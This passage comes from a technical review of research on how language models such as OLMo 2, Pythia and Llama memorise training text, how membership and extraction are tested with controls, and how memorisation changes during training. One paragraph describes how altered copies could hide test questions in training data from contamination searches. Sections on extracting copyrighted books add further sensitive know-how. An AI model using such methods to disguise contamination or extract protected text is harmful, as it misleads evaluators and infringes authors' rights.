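| 50 tokens (exact copy) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-copy version with the smallest OLMo 2 model, as one of ten experiments in a single retraining on 210 billion tokens. They deleted from the training data 1,000 sequences that an existing checkpoint could complete, and the retrained model still completed 74.4 per cent of them. Many of these sequences came from software licences and other boilerplate that exists in many slightly different versions, which may be why the share was higher than in the original experiment.

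One sequence in Liu and colleagues' experiment was the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. After the exact copies were gone, the corpus still contained one version with an ellipsis in place of a few words and another with different capitalisation. The researchers searched for such neighbours of six randomly chosen sequences and found some for all six. They counted a text as a neighbour if it was fewer than 20 token edits away from the sequence, a loose limit for a text of 50 tokens. Some neighbours were near-duplicates, while others shared only a template, such as an essay-selling site's advertisement with a different essay title.

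The few sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and a heading repeated over and over. One was a list of American presidents with their dates, which the model could have learned from other pages. The researchers found no case of a model composing a distinctive passage that was missing from its corpus.

They conclude that no value of n works well in the usual definition of membership, which counts a text as part of the training data if the two share a run of n tokens (an n-gram). If n is large, a text can count as absent even when the corpus contains several near-duplicates of it. If n is small, common phrases make unrelated texts count as members, which is why the five-token filter removed nearly a third of the corpus.

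Someone could also exploit the definition. Liu and colleagues took three recent texts of about 250 tokens each, including a Google blog post on a quantum chip, made 2,000 altered copies of each, and fine-tuned models on the copies. In some copies they replaced tokens with random ones, and in others they changed the case of letters, which changes nearly all the tokens. Even a model with half a billion weights could complete one of the texts word for word after training on copies in which every second token was random. Models trained on texts cut into 25-token pieces mostly failed to do this. A developer could hide test questions in training data this way, and a search for long shared strings would not find them.

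### What counts as a near-duplicate

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that completing a passage reflects memorisation if the model trained on near-duplicates of it, because the model has seen the passage's content. They therefore reject the idea that such completions make extraction unreliable evidence. They define a text as a member if the corpus contains a sequence of the same length within a chosen distance ε of it, for example five token edits. A control must have no such sequence in the corpus.

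This criticism of Liu and colleagues is only partly fair. They found the near-duplicates themselves and described the completed sequences as either members under another definition or too simple to prove anything. The new definition also replaces the choice of n with a choice of ε. Many of the surviving sequences came from templates, such as a genealogy site's sentence saying that a given surname's family history "is maintained by the AncientFaces community". Suppose an auditor takes the same sentence with a surname that isn't in the corpus. With a tolerance of five edits, it may count as a member because it is so close to the training pages. With a tolerance of zero, it is a non-member and can serve as a control. If the model completes it as readily as the real pages, the model has memorised the template, but the auditor has no evidence that it memorised any particular page. The tolerance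 therefore has to fit the question the auditor is asking.

The more useful part of Cooper and colleagues' reply is a way to decide when a probability is too high to be explained by predictability. They show why this is needed with an absurd extraction procedure, in which they gave the post-trained version of OLMo 2 32B a 50-token passage and asked it to repeat the passage word for word. It succeeded 70.1 per cent of the time with 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and 70.6 per cent of the time with 3,000 passages written after that data ended. The similar rates show that the model was copying from the prompt, although the first rate alone could be mistaken for massive memorisation. With this comparison, no special rule against such prompts is needed.

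Less obvious procedures can fail in the same way. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 to call a text memorised if a search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues applied a modified version of this test to Llama 2 13B. A famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky passed, but so did a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained several words from the remark itself. Passing this test therefore doesn't prove that the model memorised the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

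### Deriving a threshold from controls

The auditor scores a candidate, which is the text under test, and N controls. In most of Cooper and colleagues' experiments, the score is the probability that the model, given the opening of a passage, continues it with the true ending.

Suppose the candidate is really a non-member, chosen in the same way as the controls. Nothing then sets it apart from them, so its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it comes first is 1/(N + 1), and the chance that it is among the top K is K/(N + 1). The conformal p-value is the candidate's place from the top as a fraction of all places, with ties counted against it:

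p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

Before looking at any scores, the auditor chooses a target false-positive rate α, and claims memorisation if p ≤ α. Multiplying both sides by N + 1 gives

1 + number of controls that score at least as high ≤ α(N + 1)

The left side is a whole number, so the right side can be rounded down to K = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋. The candidate therefore passes if at most K − 1 controls match or beat it, which means that it must score strictly higher than the K-th highest control. That control's score is the threshold. A non-member passes with a probability of at most

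α_N = K / (N + 1) ≤ α

Suppose nine controls score 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.004, 0.001 and 0. With α at 20 per cent, K is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the threshold is the second-highest score, 0.12. A candidate that scores 0.20 passes because only one control scores higher, which gives p = 2/10. A candidate that scores exactly 0.12 fails because two controls match or beat it, which gives p = 3/10. With α at 5 per cent, K is 0.5 rounded down to zero, so no candidate can pass, whatever its score. The auditor needs at least 19 controls to test at 5 per cent, because 1/(19 + 1) = 0.05.

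The derivation assumes that the controls are non-members and are well matched to the candidate, but it doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores.

### The Wikipedia test on OLMo 2

Cooper and colleagues tested the OLMo 2 32B base model on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data end, and on 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, had it always pick the most probable next token, and checked whether its output matched the next 10 or the next 50 tokens of the passage.

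With 10-token endings, the model reproduced 7.54 per cent of the older passages, and the false-positive rate calculated from the controls was 1.84 per cent. The model therefore achieves about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate (1.84/7.54) on text it can't have memorised. The comparison doesn't identify which of the reproduced passages are false positives, but a researcher who had tested only the older passages would have attributed the whole 7.54 per cent to memorisation.

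A long exact match is rarer than a short one but much stronger evidence of memorisation. With 50-token endings, the model reproduced only 0.74 per cent of the older passages, but the false-positive rate was 0.04 per cent. That rate, calculated as (1 + 1)/5,001, reflects a single matching control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

These rates come from tests with very different false-positive rates, so we can't use them to tell which length reveals more memorisation. To compare the lengths fairly, Cooper and colleagues used the exact probability that the model produces each ending when it samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. They set the target false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent, which makes the threshold the fifth-highest probability among the controls. For 10-token endings the threshold was 0.95, an average probability of 0.995 per token, because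 the model could predict some controls almost perfectly. For 50-token endings it was 0.0000089, or about 0.79 per token.

The calibrated rate is the share of members above the threshold minus the false-positive rate α_N. It was 1.06 per cent for 10-token endings and 2.64 per cent for 50-token endings, although the raw rate was higher for 10-token endings. Members and controls differ even with three-token endings, but the false-positive rate at that length is about 22 per cent.

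The researchers also compared model sizes, this time sampling from the whole vocabulary and leaving out 12 controls that contained older text. These are the calibrated rates for 50-token endings:

| Target false-positive rate | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.74% | 3.68% | 3.70% |
| 1% | 7.62% | 9.08% | 11.38% |
| 10% | 15.78% | 19.82% | 23.22% |

Larger models generally memorised more, although the test showed no clear difference between 13B and 32B at the strictest level. No single column gives a definitive share of Wikipedia that a model has memorised, because looser thresholds also pick up fainter traces. Lemley and Cooper cite earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of training sequences. Researchers' different thresholds could explain part of that range.

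### When controls contain training text

A text dated after the cutoff isn't necessarily new. For example, a 2024 Wikipedia entry may reuse an older paragraph. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such cases among their 5,000 controls, and ten of them ranked at the top by score.

A few bad controls can change the result substantially, because the highest scores set the threshold. At the strictest possible level, one false positive in 5,001, the threshold is the highest control score. Removing the 12 contaminated controls raised the calibrated rate for 32B at this level from 0.44 per cent to 3.06 per cent. The first figure was an underestimate because contamination makes the test too cautious.

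If an auditor discards a control merely because its score is suspiciously high, the threshold drops and the false-positive guarantee no longer holds. Each removal needs evidence, other than the score, that the text is old. For a fully open model, the auditor can search the training corpus for the text.

### Testing a single book

The guarantee applies to texts drawn at random from a larger population, but copyright disputes usually concern how much of one particular book a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues measure this with what they call a census, scoring every passage of the book and comparing it with a newer book by the same author.

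They tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model whose training data are known to include Books3, a collection of pirated books. They moved through each book in small steps, calculating the probability of each 50-token passage given the 50 tokens before it. After checking each one by hand, they removed passages in the newer book that quoted older texts. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They then set the threshold at the highest probability among the newer book's remaining passages, rounded up to the next power of ten.

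| Book in the training data | Newer book used as control | Threshold | Share of the book above it | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

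The thresholds are stricter than they look, because a probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens is an average of 0.38 per token, which is already good prediction for a novel. None of the new book's own prose scored higher. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data too, yet only one of its windows scored above the threshold, so being in the corpus was not enough for this model to memorise a book measurably.

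The census has no estimated false-positive rate. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, so they can't be treated as independent samples. The threshold also depends on one control book, and another book by the same author might have given a higher or lower one. The last column of the table is a partial safeguard. It shows that raising the threshold 100,000-fold lowers the figures only moderately, so most of the result doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

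### Memorised but practically impossible to extract

A passage just above a threshold of 10⁻²¹ will never turn up in practice. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for n gives

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For p = 10⁻²¹, this is 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. For the earlier example of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, 580 attempts are enough.

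Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a text extractably memorised only if it passes the comparison with controls and a fixed procedure also produces it with near certainty within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, while 68.5 per cent counts as memorised. Allowing up to five token edits raises the extractable share to 18.7 per cent.

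The limit also depends on how the auditor generates text. Beam search keeps several promising continuations at each step instead of sampling one at random. Using about as much computation as 20 samples per passage, it recovered 10.4 per cent of the book word for word, including 1.8 per cent that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts. A claim that a passage can't be extracted therefore holds only for the methods and effort tried.

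The extractable share is closer to what a user could obtain from the model, while the memorised share is closer to what the weights hold about the book, whether or not anyone ever extracts it.

### False negatives, loose matches and many tests at once

A text that fails the test may still be memorised. A different prompt might lead the model to reproduce it, or the model might store it in a form that doesn't raise the probability of the exact wording. The test limits only false positives, so the calibrated rates are lower bounds when the controls are well matched.

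Good comparison texts are also hard to find. An auditor testing Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories has no new ones to compare them with, so has to use other detective fiction and accept a weaker claim. Even the Wikipedia comparison is open to doubt. Entries from 2024 often concern people and events absent from the model's training data, while facts in the older entries may also appear in news stories it trained on. The older passages could then be easier to predict even if the model had never trained on the entries. In that case the threshold would be too low and the true false-positive rate higher than the stated one. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this kind of mismatch in general, and the test can't detect it.

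The random choice of controls also adds some uncertainty. The rate of 0.1 per cent is an average over all the sets of 5,000 controls that the researchers might have drawn. The true rate is between 0.03 and 0.2 per cent for 95 per cent of these sets, and above 0.1 per cent for 44 per cent of them.

When an auditor tests many texts, some non-members will pass by chance, about five in 5,000 at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. This didn't affect the Wikipedia test, because every candidate was a known member, but it matters to anyone compiling a list of texts that a model trained on. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. With 5,000 controls, an auditor can test at most 250 texts while keeping the chance of any false claim below 5 per cent. To keep that chance below 0.1 per cent for 5,000 texts, the auditor would need about five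 million controls.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more practical because it limits the expected share of claims that are false to a chosen level, δ. The auditor sorts the p-values of J texts from lowest to highest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most rδ/J, and flags the first r texts. With 5,000 texts, 5,000 controls and δ at 5 per cent, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5,001, so the procedure flags either at least 20 texts or none. It can therefore list probable training texts but can't single out one among thousands, however high that text scores. Cooper and colleagues describe both methods but apply neither.

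## When during pre-training and mid-training is text memorised, and when is it forgotten?

With released checkpoints, an auditor can compare how well a model predicts a passage before and after training on it. The passage's source, length and difficulty stay the same, so they can't explain a change. But the model also gets better at predicting text in general between checkpoints, so the comparison still needs controls.

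Suppose a passage has an average log-likelihood of −3.2 per token at the last checkpoint before the model trains on it, and −2.6 at the next one. Over the same period, similar passages that the model hasn't reached yet rise from −3.2 to −3.0. General improvement accounts for 0.2 of the gain, and training on the passage accounts for the other 0.4. Economists call this calculation difference in differences. The auditor can repeat it at later checkpoints to see how much of the 0.4 lasts.

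To tell when a model memorised or forgot a passage, the auditor must know when the model trained on it. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used the training order of several OLMo models, including OLMo 2, and acknowledge help in reconstructing the OLMo training data. Several other checkpoint studies didn't track the order, which limits what they can show about timing.

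### From a null result to a recency effect

*Pythia* (2023) found that memorised sequences were spread almost perfectly evenly through the training order, although it had expected its models to memorise more of the text they saw late in training. The number of memorised sequences per batch followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when they occur at random and at the same average rate in every batch. The paper concluded that training order had little effect on memorisation.

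*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reached a different conclusion for the same models. It separated the immediate effect of training on a batch from the effect that remained at later checkpoints, and found that text from late in training was retained better. The smallest model, with 70 million weights, showed no lasting memorisation of any batch.

Kuditipudi and colleagues then tested for recency in five sets of models, two from Pythia and three from OLMo. They took up to a million 64-token sequences from each model's first pass through its data and computed

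ρ( log [p_model(xᵢ) / p_ref(xᵢ)], tᵢ )

Here tᵢ is the training step at which the model saw sequence xᵢ, p_ref is the probability under an independent reference model, and ρ is the rank correlation, which is positive if later sequences tend to score higher. ρ was positive for all five sets. Cleaner text at the end of training can't explain this result, because the developers had shuffled the data.

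The correlations were only about 0.001 to 0.1, far too small to support conclusions about a single passage. The Pythia study counted only exact reproductions, so it could easily have missed an effect of this size. After the first pass through the data, the first OLMo 7B trained on another 544 billion tokens, and a later version on another 2.3 trillion. Both final models still showed a trace of the order of that first pass, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴ respectively.

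The test can also catch errors in a model's documentation. According to its developers, one widely used Pythia model was trained on a deduplicated version of the corpus, but its probabilities match the order of the data in the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

### Is mid-training text memorised because it comes last?

*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, follows OLMo 2 13B through pre-training, mid-training and weight averaging. It measures the likelihood of training sequences and how many the model reproduced in a prefix test. The model memorised sequences more when they occurred more often. Text introduced in mid-training was much easier to extract than earlier text, although the model had seen it fewer times. The published abstract gives no figures, so the size of this difference is unknown, and it doesn't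 describe the tested texts or any controls.

The researchers call this a recency bias, but mid-training text differs from pre-training text in other ways besides coming later. Its web pages are of higher quality, and its synthetic mathematics, which language models often wrote to a set pattern, may be easy to predict even for a model that never saw it. Mid-training also repeats the Math Mix, and repetitions a few billion tokens apart may increase memorisation more than the same number spread over trillions. The learning rate also falls to zero during mid-training.

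*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* hypothesises that the learning rate explains the recency effect in Pythia. At a high rate, each batch moves the weights a lot, so the model would learn more from it, but later batches would also overwrite more. A low rate would reduce both the learning and the later loss.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, worked out where the two effects balance. They tested finished models on every batch of their own training data, in order, to see which batches the models predicted best. The usual training program shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. The share of the update from step i that survives in the final weights is therefore

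cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

where ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, λ is the strength of the weight decay and T is the last step. Take a run of only three steps with unrealistically large values of ηλ: 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The first step has a weight of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.216, the second 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the third 0.1. The second step counts most because it came at a high learning rate and little happened afterwards to undo it.

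These weights alone overstate how much the model keeps from early training, because an old update can lose its use as the rest of the model changes. Bergsma and colleagues correct for this with a second factor:

predicted loss = 1 − √c(t) × tᵐ

Here t is the fraction of training completed, c(t) is the normalised weight from the previous formula, and m is a number estimated from small models. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters, with correlations of about 0.98.

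In one of their experiments, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70 per cent of training. The finished model predicted batches from shortly before the drop better than later ones trained at the lower rate, so the most recent text was not the best retained. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when the rate falls gradually to zero, as in OLMo 2's mid-training, because the last few steps barely move the weights.

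For OLMo 2 13B, their formula predicts that the model best retains text from a narrow window that matches mid-training, the last 5.7 per cent of the run. The formula doesn't account for data quality, so it suggests that the model would have retained text from this period well even if Ai2 had carried on with ordinary web pages. But the formula predicts average loss, and nobody has yet compared its predictions with the extraction rates from the workshop paper on OLMo 2.

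Planting the same texts at different times also rules out content as the reason for differences in memorisation. In *Hubble* (2025), models that received the planted texts only late in training scored higher on memorisation tests than models that received them only early. When the researchers stopped inserting texts partway through training, memorisation peaked and then declined, even for texts they had inserted 256 times.

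| Comparison | Same kind of text? | Same number of exposures? | Does it separate recency from learning rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text and mid-training text in OLMo 2 | No | No | No |
| Early and late text in one shuffled run | Yes, on average | Yes, on average | No |
| Same texts planted early or late | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text from before and after a sudden drop in the learning rate | Yes, on average | Yes, on average | Partly |

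Together, these comparisons make it very likely that timing contributes to the result for OLMo 2, but they don't show how much. The released data would allow a better test. Mid-training used only a small sample of the web pages that passed the quality filter. If Ai2 drew that sample at random, an auditor could compare how much the model memorised from pages in the sample and from pages left out. The two groups would otherwise be alike, so any difference would come from the extra training during mid-training.

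The mid-training runs offer another test, since a passage may come early in one run and late in another. Kuditipudi and colleagues generated text with one of three 7B checkpoints that had trained on the same 50 billion tokens in different orders, and compared the text's likelihood under all three. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value for identifying the right checkpoint was 0.0014. This shows that order within mid-training affects the model, but not that later passages are easier to extract. A direct test of that could not separate the effect of recency from that of learning rate, because the rate falls during each run. Separating them would require repeating mid-training at a constant rate.

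### Do models memorise most text early?

Some checkpoint studies seem to contradict the recency effect. In *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, Leybzon and Kervadec (2024) tested the first OLMo 7B at 112 checkpoints, 5,000 steps apart. They took the first 64 tokens of about 1.2 million training documents, gave each checkpoint 32 tokens from each document and checked whether it produced the other 32 exactly. The final model reproduced 26,423 sequences, or 2.2 per cent. Half of these had first appeared within the first 6 per cent of training.

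The first checkpoint after the start of training reproduced 3,096 sequences, and the final model still reproduced all but 188 of them. Leybzon and Kervadec conclude that early memories "crystallise". They tentatively advise developers to put sensitive text in the middle of training, when the number of memorised sequences grew more slowly.

However, they didn't check when the model had seen each sequence. By that first checkpoint it had processed about 1 per cent of its training data. If the data were shuffled, it had seen only about 12,000 of the sequences, and would have had to memorise a quarter of them after one exposure. That is implausible, because the finished model reproduced only 2.2 per cent. Most of the 3,096 sequences were probably easy to predict or had near-duplicates elsewhere in the corpus. Leybzon and Kervadec removed exact duplicates from their sample and found very few,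 but a small sample of a huge corpus will rarely contain both copies of a text.

Leybzon and Kervadec also tried to rule out the learning rate by repeating the study on a Pythia model, which they describe as having no learning-rate schedule. But *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* relates its Pythia results to a cosine schedule, so the repetition doesn't rule out the learning rate. Leybzon and Kervadec say that their experiments can't prove that order affects memorisation, so the advice about sensitive text should wait for an experiment that can.

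*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes three phases in Pythia's training. Up to about step 5,000 of 143,000, memorisation develops alongside basic grammar. Between then and about step 20,000, the mechanisms behind memorisation settle. After that, training mostly maintains existing memories. For the 1B model, the researchers compared 64 sequences that the final model could reproduce with 64 that it couldn't. Half of each group occurred more than five times in the training data and half five times or fewer.

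Among the rarer sequences, the ones that the final model would reproduce already had a lower loss than the others at step 1,000. By then the model had completed only 0.7 per cent of its training and had probably been trained on at most one in 28 of these sequences. The early difference must therefore come largely from something else, such as related texts or the predictability of the sequences. The three phases may describe well how the model becomes able to reproduce these sequences, but they don't show when it learned from the sequences themselves.

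The study also simulated updates at the released checkpoints to estimate how training on other text affects what the model has memorised. These updates tended to damage the model's memory of frequent sequences, which suggests that it retains them only because they keep recurring in the training data. On average, the updates had almost no effect on rare sequences that the model had memorised. This may explain why a few texts stay memorised after one or two exposures while most don't.

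An early signal can still help predict memorisation, whatever its cause. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, a 2023 study of Pythia, found that a model's own intermediate checkpoints predict what it will memorise better than smaller, fully trained models do. Eichin and colleagues could classify their 128 sequences as memorised or not with 90.6 per cent accuracy at step 10,000, against 84.4 per cent from the loss alone. But half of their sequences were memorised. In a real corpus, where only a few per cent are, a method with this accuracy would produce mostly false positives. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, still list predicting which individual sequences a model will memorise as an open problem.

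### Texts that disappear and return

A model can forget a memorised sequence and later reproduce it again. Leybzon and Kervadec found that the checkpoint three quarters of the way through training reproduced 4,722 sequences that the previous checkpoint had not. All but 129 of these had been reproduced at some earlier point, and about half of the 4,722 were forgotten again by the next checkpoint.

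The test itself may cause much of this. If the true token has a probability of 0.49 and another has 0.50, the model picks the wrong one and fails. A tiny change in the weights can reverse the order, even though the true token's probability has barely changed. Small numerical differences in hardware and software can also change the result, which is probably why Eichin and colleagues couldn't reproduce 10 to 20 per cent of the sequences that earlier researchers had recorded as memorised by the same Pythia models.

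The same effect explains why the number of memorised sequences in Leybzon and Kervadec's main graph jumps by 4,177 at the last checkpoint. The graph counts only sequences that the final model reproduces, so it leaves out any that other checkpoints reproduce but the final one happens not to. When they instead chose the sequences from the checkpoint three-quarters of the way through training, the jump moved to that checkpoint.

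In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied texts that Pythia 1B and Amber 7B had seen only once, leaving out simple and repetitive ones. They gave each checkpoint 32 tokens of a text and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the true next 64. For many texts, the count rose and fell during training with no overall trend. Some texts needed more than 50 edits at one checkpoint and fewer than 10 at a later one, although the model had not seen them in between. The paper calls these latent memories.

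To find out whether the earlier checkpoint already held such texts, they added a little random noise to all its weights, generated a continuation, and repeated this 200 times. The best attempt often came close to the true text, but not for texts that the model had never seen, or had seen but never reproduced. Sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model at each of four levels of randomness didn't reliably recover the texts, so a single near tie between two tokens can't be the whole explanation.

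The claim that one exposure was enough is less secure. Duan and colleagues counted a text as repeated only if another training example shared at least 30 tokens in a row with it, so near-duplicates could remain. Two of their printed examples, an automatic message from a chat channel for the Ubuntu operating system and a blog's disclaimer about product reviews, look like templates. Biderman and colleagues warn that when a model seems to have memorised such text after a single exposure, it has often reconstructed it instead. Duan and colleagues also chose the latent texts because a later checkpoint could reproduce them, but they didn't choose the unseen control texts in that way. A fairer control would be an unseen text that some later checkpoint completes before training on it.

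Still, latent memories are a further reason not to rely on a failed prefix test. The latent texts had a much lower loss than ordinary unmemorised texts, even while the model failed to reproduce them. Measuring likelihood is therefore a better check than the prefix test, and it takes less compute than adding noise.

Invented facts avoid the problem of hidden copies. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues resumed training from OLMo checkpoints at 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens and inserted new facts, either as repeated copies or as paraphrases. Forgetting followed a power law, fast at first and then ever slower. They extrapolated the curves to estimate when the gain from the inserted text would disappear. By these estimates, the 7B model retained exact wording longest at the latest checkpoint, and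 at all three checkpoints it retained the wording longer after paraphrases than after identical copies. Inserting documents into a longer rerun can test how far such projections hold.

### Do these patterns hold for other models?

Many of these results come from Pythia, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens and had no mid-training. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 finished models from six families, including three generations of OLMo. Larger models memorised a larger share of the sampled text in every family, including OLMo 2. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) had found that larger models also forget less during training.

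Memorisation rates varied by up to a hundredfold between families. StarCoder, which trained only on code, reproduced nearly 10 per cent of the tested sequences, while the first OLMo had the lowest rate. Olmo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger corpus. Code and other highly structured text made up 74 per cent of what Pythia 12B memorised but only 40 per cent of what OLMo 2 32B memorised. Part of that gap arises because the researchers counted a mixed category in OLMo 2's data as ordinary prose.

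An auditor therefore can't apply a rate from Pythia to OLMo 2. The comparison also covers only finished models, so it doesn't show when during training text is memorised or forgotten.

### Why averaged models can reproduce more text

According to the workshop paper on OLMo 2, the merged models Ai2 made by averaging mid-training runs often reproduce more training text than any of the individual models they combine, although the merged models' loss suggests less overfitting. The researchers call this a merging anomaly.

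It seems to conflict with *Cheap Forgetting*, in which researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on a corpus containing 100 planted 16-digit numbers. The fine-tuned model reproduced 97 per cent of the numbers. Averaging its weights equally with those of the original model reduced this to zero.

The difference probably comes from what the averaged models have in common. The original Llama model was not trained on the planted numbers, whereas OLMo 2's mid-training runs share their starting point and much of their data. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) reports that averaging more models reduced memorisation of text that only one of them was trained on and increased memorisation of text that all of them were trained on.

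Extraction can rise along with loss because extraction depends on whether each correct token is the most probable one, while loss depends on how probable it is. Suppose each of three models gives the three tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.45, with the low value at a different token in each model. At that token, some wrong token has a probability of 0.50, so none of the models reproduces the passage when it always picks the most probable token. Now suppose the averaged model gives all three tokens 0.70. It reproduces the passage, but its loss is higher because the passage's total probability has fallen from 0.44 to 0.34. This would produce the pattern reported for OLMo 2, though whether it happened there is unknown.

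The runs that Ai2 averaged could test whether shared training explains the anomaly. For the 13B model, the run on 300 billion tokens must include web pages that the three runs on 100 billion didn't. If shared training is the explanation, averaging should make those pages harder to extract and the Math Mix, which all four runs used, easier to extract. This comparison, too, would need control texts that none of the runs had seen.

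## What does inserting documents into a rerun of OLMo 2's training show?

Checkpoint comparisons depend on what Ai2's original training run contained. Because Ai2 published the recipe, researchers can also repeat part of the training with one thing changed. Chang and colleagues did this on a small scale when they resumed training from OLMo checkpoints with invented facts. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm repeated the entire 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B with thousands of extra documents inserted. They measured how much a single exposure to a document changes the model.

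### The rerun and its twin

The ideal experiment would train two models that differ only in whether one document was in the data. Banaei and colleagues needed to train only one of their two models, because Ai2 had already trained the other. Ai2 released three mid-training runs of the 1B model, with random seeds 42, 666 and 42069. The researchers used the seed 42 run as the control, which they call the twin. Their own run, the treated model, started from the same pre-training checkpoint and processed the same text in the same order, except where they had inserted documents.

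The researchers worked out the order of the training data from the training code and the seed. The code cuts the text into chunks of 4,096 tokens and uses 512 chunks for each of the 23,852 weight updates. They replaced 24,081 of the run's 12.2 million chunks, or 0.2 per cent. The inserted documents contain 67.3 million tokens.

The rerun also showed why an auditor needs the code as well as the settings. Ai2's settings file sets the strength of a small penalty term in the loss to 0.00001, but the training program ignores this value and uses one ten times as large. Anyone who rewrote the program from the settings alone would have trained a slightly different model. The safeguard that leaves repetitive strings out of the loss also excluded 43 of the inserted chunks. Two documents had only one chunk each, and both chunks were excluded, so the model never learned from those documents.

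### Pairs decided by a coin flip

Most of the candidates were arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The researchers searched all of OLMo 2's pre-training and mid-training data for passages of at least 40 words that also appeared in documents meant to be new to the model. They replaced 156 candidates that contained such passages. Shorter or paraphrased overlaps may remain.

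They then formed 7,814 pairs, matching documents from the same source that had similar lengths and that the model predicted about equally well before mid-training. A coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert and which to hold out as the matched control, so the two groups differed only by chance before the insertion.

The gain of a document d is the difference between its average log-likelihood per token, L, under the two models:

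τ(d) = L_treated(d) − L_twin(d)

The within-pair effect is the average, over all pairs, of

τ(inserted document) − τ(held-out partner)

Both are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. As in the comparison of checkpoints, subtracting the control's change leaves the part due to training on the document. If an inserted paper gains 0.065 nats and its control gains 0.042, the insertion accounts for 0.023.

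### What one exposure leaves

The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. On average, the inserted document gained 0.0221 nats per token more than its partner, and it gained more in 85.4 per cent of pairs. If insertion had no effect, the sign of each pair's difference would be random. The researchers flipped the signs at random 100,000 times, and the average difference never came close to the observed one.

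An effect of 0.0221 makes each token about 2.2 per cent more probable. This makes a 50-token passage about three times as probable, since e^(50 × 0.0221) ≈ 3. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would rise to 3 × 10⁻²⁰, which is still too low for anyone to extract it. A prefix test would therefore miss almost all of this effect.

Likelihood also identifies few individual documents, because the differences vary a lot from pair to pair, with a standard deviation (0.0309) larger than the effect. With the gain as the score, the AUC is 0.767. This is lower than the 85.4 per cent for matched pairs because the AUC compares each member with all the non-members, including those from other sources. The test identifies only 3.8 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and 0.19 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent.

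How far an auditor can trust a flagged document depends on the prevalence π, the share of members among the documents tested:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

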